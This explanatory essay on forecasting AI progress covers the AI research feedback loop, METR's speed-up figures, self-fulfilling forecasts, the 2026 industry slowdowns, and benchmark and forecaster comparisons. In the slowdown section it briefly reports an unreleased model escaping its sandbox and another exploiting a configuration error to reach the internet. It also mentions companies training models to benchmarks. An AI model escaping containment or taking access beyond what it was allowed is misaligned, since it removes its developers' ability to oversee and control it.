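Without AI, G would be T + n, so the loop multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − s). At s = 0.5, half the critical strength, progress settles at twice its old speed. METR's figure of 1.9 would correspond to s = 0.47 if progress had already settled, but it probably hasn't.

In September 2026, before METR's study came out, Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the loop actually is. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes λ/β equal to 1. In Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, those 15 points must also multiply research effort by about ten, or roughly 15% per point.

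They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents. Over 15 points, that multiplies research effort by less than four. The loop's strength is then just under 0.6, so it isn't self-sustaining. By the formula above, however, it would eventually make progress about 2.4 times as fast as without AI. Their "no" is therefore compatible with METR's doubling.

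The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. If they exaggerate by a constant factor, the factor cancels out and the growth per point doesn't change. A more serious problem is that engineers' productivity is only one part of research effort, so 9% is probably too high.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of how fast algorithms improve that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. If the right figure is tenfold and research effort still triples, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, below their estimate of 9%, which changes the answer from no to yes. The lowest estimate for frontier models, 2.5-fold, would raise the threshold to about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calibration as very rough and think the return on each point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining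 acceleration in the near future.

Passing the threshold might also bring only a temporary growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each taking half of the computation, and AI improves only the second. Even if the second step comes to need no computation, the total falls by half, so efficiency at most doubles. The loop could look very strong while AI is improving the second step, then weaken sharply once little improvement remains. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model. An outsider watching a benchmark index couldn't easily distinguish the start of a spurt from the start of longer-lasting growth.

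Revenue from better AI can also strengthen the loop by paying for more chips and data. This effect is slower because companies have to raise the money and build the data centres.

### Revising a forecast after a surprise

The AI Futures Project's August model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more, the size implied by METR's figures. That forecast had just failed, so Lifland and colleagues needed a new one from the same model for their post of 10 November.

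They kept the model and all its parameter ranges but threw away most of the results. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about as much as METR's figures imply, and looked at when those runs reached a Superhuman AI Researcher. The median was February 2027. They also made several simpler forecasts:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, only runs matching METR | February 2027 |
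| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | during 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters, and the two for uplift per point depend on how much automation there already was a year earlier. Davidson's model applies only if software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues leave as an open question. The forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 and give a probability of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

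Keeping only the matching runs is a legitimate way to use evidence if the model's equations are right and the measurement is accurate, but both conditions are doubtful here.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, is consistent with a speed-up from AI of between about 1.2 and 2.6. In an example with invented numbers, the August model gives 66% to a speed-up of 1.2, 30% to 1.4 and 4% to 1.7. In the same example, METR is 0.3 times as likely to report its figures if the truth is 1.2 as if it is 1.7, and 0.6 times as likely if it is 1.4. Multiplying each probability by its relative likelihood and rescaling to total 100% gives 47%, 43% and 10%. The evidence more than doubles the probability of 1.7 but leaves it unlikely, whereas filtering on 1.7 raises it to 100%. A forecaster who trusted the August model would therefore have changed their forecast much less than filtering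 does.

A forecaster who doesn't trust the model has a different problem. Suppose they had thought there was a 10% chance that its equations were badly wrong, and that a model with better equations would have given a 30% chance to a speed-up this large. If they accept METR's figure, the chance that the equations are wrong rises to

(0.1 × 0.30)/(0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 45%

The surprise is then nearly as good a reason to replace the model as to believe its fastest runs. Running more simulations won't help, because they all use the same equations. The forecasters looked for errors in the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusions.

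In the median run that survives the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This claim about the present can be checked, but there is little outside evidence for it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR's researchers found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful. If AI's taste is worse than in the surviving runs, the speed-up must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from faster coding or from running many more agents. A run can therefore match METR's number with the wrong cause of the speed-up, and different causes could have quite different effects on the following year.

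A single measurement also shows the level of the speed-up but not how fast it is rising. When Lifland and colleagues additionally required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. Most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had climbed more steeply than a rise from 1.2 in May, and steeper climbs reach the milestone sooner. A series of such measurements would constrain the forecast far better than one.

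The simple methods avoid the August model's tail, and their later dates suggest that the February median depends a good deal on the selected runs. The six dates in the table roughly agree on 2027, but this is weaker support than six independent estimates would give, because nearly all of them use data from one company over the same year. If Anthropic's progress was temporarily fast, most of the dates are too early.

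The filtered model can at least be tested soon, because it gives an even chance that the milestone arrives by February 2027. If a sceptical alternative gives a 5% chance, and the milestone has not arrived by the end of that month, the odds in favour of the filtered model over the alternative fall by about half.

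## When forecasts change what labs and governments do

The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 could also prove wrong because people believe it. Lifland and colleagues published it alongside a call for a pause. If companies heed that call, the milestone will come later, however good the forecasting model is.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

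In a footnote he described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event. This is now usually called a self-defeating forecast.

AI forecasts need a looser definition of "self-fulfilling", because a published date rarely causes an outcome by itself. A date is self-fulfilling if publishing it moves the outcome closer to that date, and self-defeating if publishing it moves the outcome further away.

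Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts both make a forecaster's record a misleading guide to how well they understood the subject. If a rumour causes a bank to fail, whoever started it can cite the failure as proof that they were right all along. If a forecast that AI will soon be able to do the work of an AI researcher prompts a successful pause, critics can cite the absence of such a system as proof that the forecaster was an alarmist.

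### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Two papers answered him in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied prices. The other, by Herbert Simon, studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog.

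Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the argument. A private prediction, which the forecaster tells nobody, can't affect anything. A public one can, so the outcome is a function of the published forecast F:

outcome = R(F)

The forecast F comes true if the outcome it leads to, R(F), equals F. The 1954 papers showed that at least one such forecast exists if the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. This is because, on a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

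Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a milestone arrives after

24 + 0.5F months

Suppose a later forecast makes investors spend less, so that each extra month in the forecast delays the milestone by half a month, starting from a baseline of 24 months. If the forecaster publishes 24 months, the milestone arrives after 36, and if the forecaster publishes 60, it arrives after 54. A forecast of 48 months is correct, because the baseline of 24 plus half of 48 is 48.

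Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but finding it requires knowing how people will react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how many people believe the forecast. In the same example, suppose that the milestone would arrive after 36 months if everyone ignored the forecast, and that only half of the investors believe it. The outcome is then halfway between 36 and 24 + 0.5F, or 30 + 0.25F, and the correct forecast is 40 months instead of 48. A forecaster who wrongly assumes that everyone believes the forecast would publish 48 months and see the milestone arrive after 42, a six-month error that could occur even with a perfect understanding of AI.

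The requirement for limits is also a problem for forecasts of arrival dates, because a milestone may never arrive and so has no latest possible date. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing the probability that the milestone arrives by a given year, which always lies between 0% and 100%.

### Thresholds

Suppose the milestone would arrive in 12 months without a pause, and the government has promised to impose a pause if the published forecast is under 18 months. The pause would delay the milestone to 36 months.

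| Published forecast | Government's response | Actual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Pause | 36 months |
| 17 months | Pause | 36 months |
| 18 months | No pause | 12 months |
| 36 months | No pause | 12 months |

No single published date is correct. Publishing a date less than 18 months away leads to arrival after 36 months, and publishing a date 18 or more months away leads to arrival after 12 months.

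Publishing a probability can make it inaccurate. For example, a milestone might be certain to arrive within 18 months unless the government pauses development. If the government pauses whenever the published chance of arrival in that time exceeds 50%, a forecast of 51% causes a pause and the true chance falls to zero, while a forecast of 50% causes no pause and the true chance is 100%.

Such jumps are common because many decisions are yes or no. A regulator permits a training run or blocks it, and companies want a law to state exactly when it applies. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors consider smooth reactions so unrealistic that the 1954 result hardly ever applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an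 otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

In the example, the forecast with the smallest error is 18 months, which is off by six. It is also the earliest forecast that avoids the pause. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to publish it, even though they know the milestone is 12 months away and the government would want to act. Forecasters can improve their accuracy scores in both of the ways that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish: "learning", which means predicting the existing situation better, and "steering", which means moving the situation to where it is easier to predict.

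*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be right on average even when reactions jump, but this is of little use for milestones. In the example, the forecaster could publish 18 months three times out of four and slightly less the fourth time. The average arrival would then be 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 36 = 18 months, as predicted, but each forecast would miss by 6 or 18 months. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can be right on average while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. And because a milestone happens only once, the errors in forecasting it can't average out.

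A government can avoid the problem by tying the pause to a measurement instead of a forecast. If it pauses development when a model passes a certain test, the forecaster can predict the pause like any other event and include the delay in the published date. But the government then acts only once the capability exists, which may be too late.

### Forecasting again after people react

Most AI forecasters revise their dates every few months and could hope to find the correct one by trial and error. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied when this works. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then refits its model to the new data, which changes customers' behaviour again.

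They proved that repeated refitting settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty for errors, and β limits how fast the slope of that penalty can change. For a single date and squared errors, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that moving the forecast by one month must move the outcome by less than one month.

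The investment example meets this condition, because a one-month change in the forecast moves the outcome by half a month. The threshold example doesn't meet it. Even when a correct date exists, forecasters may be unable to reach it. Suppose the government replaces its threshold with a sliding scale. A forecast of 24 months or more brings no delay, a forecast of 12 months or less brings the full 24-month delay, and forecasts in between bring a proportionate delay. Between those limits, a forecast of F months makes the milestone arrive after 60 − 2F months, so a forecast of 20 months is correct. But each one-month change in the forecast moves the outcome by two months.

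| Reaction | Successive forecasts, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investors respond mildly | 24, 36, 42, 45, 46.5 … | Settles at 48 |
| Pause below 18 months | 12, 36, 12, 36 … | Never settles |
| Sliding scale | 19, 22, 16, 28, 12, 36, 12 … | Never settles, though 20 is correct |

On the sliding scale, a forecaster who starts one month from the right answer ends up jumping between 12 and 36.

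The theorem assumes that the forecaster sees the result of each forecast before making the next one, and that people always react to the same forecast in the same way. Neither assumption holds for AI milestones. Between updates, forecasters see new budgets and announced pauses but not the milestone's arrival, and readers who have heard several alarming dates may stop reacting to them. The theory is more useful for explaining why published dates might swing back and forth than for finding the right date.

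### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the best-known technological forecast that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint roadmaps setting out what each future generation of chips would require and when. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it.

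A shared date helped because no chipmaker could make smaller transistors alone. It needed new machines, materials and design software from other firms, and those firms would not spend years developing them unless they expected customers to be ready at the same time. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". He finds that in a group of only trackers, a public forecast can come true if everyone believes it, even where no correct private forecast is possible.

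It is unclear how much the forecast sped up improvements in chips, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it. The doubling had been going on for several years before Moore wrote about it. Many of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied also improved exponentially, and few of them had similar roadmaps. Technical difficulties could also delay chipmakers despite the target. Intel planned to introduce its 10-nanometre chips around 2016 but did not ship them in large numbers until 2019. The roadmaps probably made progress more regular and may have made it faster.

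AI developers have no joint roadmap of this kind, but their suppliers are in a similar position because chip factories, data centres and power stations take years to build. If suppliers believe a forecast of fast growth in computing power, they will build enough for it to happen. If they doubt the forecast and build less, the resulting shortage may keep growth below what was predicted.

### How forecasts might speed up or slow down AI

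An early forecast for a milestone could attract investment, which would bring the milestone closer. But better AI leads to both earlier forecasts and more investment, so the two would appear together even if no investor read a forecast. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest listing in history. This was two weeks after METR reported that the company's progress had doubled in speed, and nine days after the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast. However, Anthropic was already preparing the sale when METR's report came out, and investors could also look at the company's revenue.

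Forecasts could also intensify a race. Merton observed that when two nations believe war is inevitable, each arms itself against the other, which makes war more likely. AI companies may similarly hurry because they expect rivals to reach a milestone first. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories work under this pressure, so their letter is good evidence that it exists, but it doesn't show that published forecasts add much to what companies already infer from each other's products.

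A benchmark that features in forecasts can also become a target. If companies train their models for the test, the models reach a high score before they have the ability it was supposed to represent. METR has suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', so companies probably differ in how much they do this. But companies have other reasons to want high scores, including advertising.

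Using a measurement as a limit creates the opposite incentive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree not to cross certain capability thresholds until researchers can understand and monitor AI better. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that the limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A company near the limit would then have a reason to improve its models in ways that perplexity doesn't capture. A forecaster who tracked only perplexity would see progress stop even as the models kept improving in other ways.

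The evidence is clearest for secrecy, because a company has stated its motive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to METR's report by saying the details would help other companies go faster. In the same statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he called the details commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore changed what it published because of how it expected readers to react. However, it withheld an explanation of its progress, not a predicted date, and commercial sensitivity alone might have led it to do so. The redactions may slow down competitors, but they also leave outside forecasters with less information.

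### What prompted the slowdowns of 2026

Safety measures and regulation could delay a milestone, and by the end of 2026 companies had slowed some of their own work. It is harder to establish whether forecasts caused the slowdown, because serious incidents happened in the same months.

OpenAI's two pauses were reactions to incidents and can be explained without a forecast. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier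 AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The employees' letter, by contrast, was about the future. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then develop too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down if necessary. They were reacting to an expectation that probably came more from their own work than from any published forecast date.

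The essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September is a mixed case. He called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and argued that AI's growing ability to build the next generation was driving progress. But he was writing after the August escape and amid growing public concern about runaway AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. METR's report came out in November, so it can't have prompted this, though Anthropic already had much of the data behind it.

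Agreement in principle did not immediately lead to binding rules. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary in *AISN #83*. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Of the steps taken so far, this looks most like a response to a forecast. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

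The waiting period targets the feedback loop that METR and the AI Futures Project had described earlier that month. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that either publication caused the decision. Amodei's stated reason was that the next model needed better security and alignment, meaning that it should reliably act as its developers intend. He had also wanted a slower pace since September. The Axios article reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, which is a judgement about existing systems. In his 22 November proposal, Pachocki referred more directly to a date, warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, but he didn't specify the first limit or when it would apply.

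The measures so far are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, so the delay sets progress back by less than six weeks. Amodei has said he will extend it, though, if he isn't satisfied with security by January. If the company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers without the newest one about 12% of the time. They could still use the previous model, so they would lose less than 12% of the help they get from AI.

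Amodei has also suggested that Congress consider a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same four-month cycle, that would withhold the newest model for half to three-quarters of the time, which could noticeably weaken the feedback loop. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's proposals would burden small companies with costs that only large ones can afford. A forecast that extends to 2028 depends partly on American politics, since Donald Trump opposes broad restrictions but the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, may pursue new rules.

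### Conditional forecasts and their limits

A forecaster can deal with the threshold example by publishing two dates: 12 months without a pause and 36 months with one. Both can be correct whatever the government decides. These are conditional forecasts. To get a single probability from them, the forecaster also has to say how likely the condition is:

P(milestone) = P(milestone if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(milestone if slowdown) × P(slowdown)

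Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and 25% with one, and gives the slowdown itself a 30% chance. The overall probability is

0.70 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 56.5%

If the forecast then alarms enough people to raise the chance of a slowdown to 60%, the overall probability falls to 43%, but the two conditional forecasts stay the same. Readers' reactions are still hard to predict, but they now affect only one input, the chance of a slowdown, which the forecaster has stated and others can dispute.

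Conditional forecasts can also be mistaken for causal claims. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win the next election. The answer may be yes simply because a bad economy turns voters against the party in power. In that case, the forecast is correct but doesn't show whether electing Democrats harms the economy.

AI slowdowns could easily produce the same confusion, because rapid progress makes a slowdown more likely. In this invented example, fast and slow progress are equally likely. The chance of a slowdown is 80% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. The table gives the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028.

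| | With a slowdown | Without a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| If progress is fast | 60% | 95% |
| If progress is slow | 5% | 20% |
| Conditional forecast | 54% | 34% |
| Causal forecast | 32.5% | 57.5% |

A slowdown makes the milestone less likely whether progress is fast or slow. Yet the conditional forecast is higher with a slowdown than without one, because 40 of the 45 percentage points of probability on a slowdown come from cases where progress is fast. Reading those figures as cause and effect would lead someone to conclude that slowing down makes the milestone more likely. The causal forecast assumes that someone imposes or prevents the slowdown regardless of how fast progress is, so it weights the first two rows equally. The formula for the overall probability uses the conditional figures, but a government considering a pause needs the causal ones.

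Forecasters can get closer to the causal answer by adding conditions, such as the speed of progress before the slowdown. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for AI forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Nobody can replay real AI policy decisions this way, so the causal effect of a real slowdown will remain an estimate.

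A vague condition can also make a forecast almost impossible to refute. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, people could argue about whether Anthropic's six-week delay was a "substantial deliberate slowdown". The AI Futures Project's August forecasts were conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible, and on a literal reading, an 11-day pause would break that condition.

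Forecasters may decide afterwards which forecasts count, which can make their record look better than it is. Suppose someone gives each of a series of milestones a 75% chance of arriving on time, counts the ones that do, and excludes the ones that don't by blaming a slowdown. Each success has a Brier score of 0.06 and each failure would have scored 0.56. Because the failures are excluded, the average is 0.06 however bad the forecasts were.

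Resolution criteria for the condition would prevent this. A forecaster could define a slowdown in advance as, for example, more than 60 total days in 2027 when any of the three leading companies has stopped training frontier models. They could also state how much lateness a shorter delay excuses, so that a six-week pause doesn't excuse a milestone that is a year late. If they also publish a probability for the slowdown, others can score that probability even when the condition fails.

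## Predicting the next few months

Trajectory predictions and event predictions usually look only a few months ahead, which leaves people little time to react to them.

### Predicting a model before training it

AI companies can predict one number very well before they train a large model. This is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text and is the logarithm of perplexity. The company first trains several small models with the same methods and increasing amounts of compute, then fits a curve to their losses. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the curve:

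L(C) = c/C^γ + h

C is training compute, h is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and c and γ determine how much loss above h remains at a given C.

In an invented example, the loss can't fall below h = 1.70, and small runs of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations end with losses of 2.70, 2.41 and 2.20. The part of the loss above h shrinks by about 29% with every tenfold increase in compute, so a run of 10²⁵ operations should end with a loss of about 1.88. A real company also has to estimate h. It needs more than three runs, because three would determine the curve's three constants but leave no data to test it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

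The company has big advantages here because it chooses the compute and the data, holds its methods fixed and can do many small runs. But no one can tell from a loss of 1.88 whether the model can fix a bug.

### Predicting benchmark scores from outside

Outsiders usually want to predict benchmark scores, and they can't train the small models. Relating scores directly to compute is hard because developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute, and a model family usually has only three to five members.

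Ruan and colleagues therefore compared models by their results on other tests. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. A single dimension, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three dimensions accounted for about 97%. They then used an S-curve to convert each model's position on those three dimensions into a predicted score on a different task.

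To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The errors were much smaller than when they predicted from compute. The tasks included some that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that success seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. With enough models in between, the jump looked like a steep but smooth S-curve. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions were mostly accurate, though some were slightly off for a set of school mathematics problems.

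The evidence is thinner for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The held-out models were versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark, and only GPT-4 on the other. The method also can't predict how next year's models will perform, because it needs each model's scores on standard benchmarks first.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, added the calendar. They compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores, starting from either compute or release date. Some went straight to the benchmark. Others first predicted general ability, measured either by a model's combined benchmark results or by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues tested all six on 38 existing models, fitting to the older ones and predicting the newer ones. The table gives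 the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points:

| Starting from | Straight to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through combined benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute once the method included a measure of general ability, perhaps because release date also reflects better algorithms. The forecast errors were substantial for such a short range, since some test periods lasted only two months. Few frontier models were available for testing, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

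Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their real forecasts, because Elo ratings were public for nearly every frontier model. In February 2025 they predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the highest published scores at the turn of the year. The forecast was therefore about six points too high, less than the method's typical error in the earlier test. That is a good result for a forecast made 11 months ahead. The overestimate was surprising because they had warned that the forecast might be too low, as it didn't account for reasoning models. One possible explanation is that their curve could rise to 100%, whereas faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below that.

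They also forecast 54% for agents in a simple scaffold. The difference comes mostly from software and effort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their own scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, so a forecast of "the score" in January 2026 could be right or wrong depending on who ran the test. For the same month, they forecast 55% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, with a simple scaffold and 66% with a better one. They also forecast 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering where 1 is the human expert level. Checking the simple-scaffold and RE-Bench forecasts fairly would require running newer models in the original set-ups.

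*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links scores to capability and difficulty with an equation that accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the equation fits existing scores, so they overstate how well it forecasts new ones. In a harder test, the researchers extended the trend using only data up to September 2024. The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's progress, though they had deliberately chosen a difficult cutoff, just before reasoning models appeared. The most systematic follow-up is Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves, each used to predict the next six months.

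### Why scores near zero are hard to extend

All of these methods use an S-curve, and a score in the middle of the curve is far more informative than one at the bottom. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and AI's log-odds of success rise by 2 a year. A score of 50% has a sampling error of about five points, which is 0.2 in log-odds or just over a month of progress, so a forecaster can extend the curve from there with some confidence.

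A model that scores zero could have any of these success rates:

| True success rate | Chance of scoring 0 out of 100 | Time until models reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 21 months |
| 1% | 37% | 28 months |
| 0.1% | 90% | 41 months |
| 0.01% | 99% | 55 months |

After a row of zeros, the next score may be easy to predict, because it will probably be zero again. It is harder to predict when scores will start to rise, and the zeros also give no information about how steep the rise will be.

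Ruan and colleagues partly worked around this problem by using other benchmarks on which the same models had useful scores. They could often predict the point at which performance on a task would rise sharply, using models that did only slightly better than chance on it. The method works if success on the new task depends on skills that the older benchmarks measure.

### One question from wording to score

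Event questions need more judgement. One question in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. The version below and all its numbers are invented.

The word "restrict" could include a minor noise rule, so the question setter asks whether any US governor will sign a law between 1 June and 31 August that stops permits for new data centres statewide for at least six months.

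Two bills have passed a committee. Of 40 similar bills that got that far in the past, four became law in time, a base rate of 10%. If the two bills' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one becomes law in time is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

**News.** On 1 July, one bill passes the first chamber of its legislature. The forecaster judges this six times as likely when a law is coming as when one isn't, and raises the probability of a law from 19% to 58%. On 1 August, the governor threatens a veto. The forecaster judges this four times as likely when no law is coming, and lowers the probability to 26%.

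**Resolution.** The legislature amends the bill and the governor signs it on 30 August, so the answer is yes.

The Brier scores for the three months average 0.46 (0.66, 0.18 and 0.55). Someone who had said 50% all summer would have scored 0.25. If the governor had vetoed the bill, the three forecasts would have averaged 0.15, much better than the constant 50%. Each forecast may have been sensible, but one question isn't enough to tell. The Metaculus Cup uses a different formula, but it also rewards people for being close to the right answer for longer.

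AI forecasters go through much the same steps. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives a final probability. The main advantage of such systems is how much research they can do. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes Preseen's agent reading Amharic election results in PDFs for one Cup question. The author also reports that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability and fail to open web pages that people can read.

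### AI against the best human forecasters

In mid-2025 expert forecasters still had a clear lead over AI. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used two quarters of a Metaculus tournament and found that the best models' Brier scores seemed to beat the human crowd's but were significantly worse than the experts'. Three comparisons in 2026 put AI roughly level with strong human forecasters.

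ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for Cassi AI was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value doesn't prove equality, because it can also result from too little data. The Institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

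The "dataset questions", which make up half of the benchmark, suit computers especially well. They are generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, so looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates helps a lot. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. The "market questions" come from prediction platforms and more often require judgement about a one-off event. In July, Cassi AI's system became the first to rank above the median superforecast on those too.

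Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much this shows. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are much like dataset questions. An AI system could also do well by repeating the market price, and Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Copying a good price is a sensible way to be accurate, but it doesn't help a government with a question that no market covers.

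A more basic weakness is that the Institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024. It uses their old results to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and these estimates become less reliable every month. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

The Metaculus Cup is useful because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. On 5 September an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In the spring Cup, people took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third.

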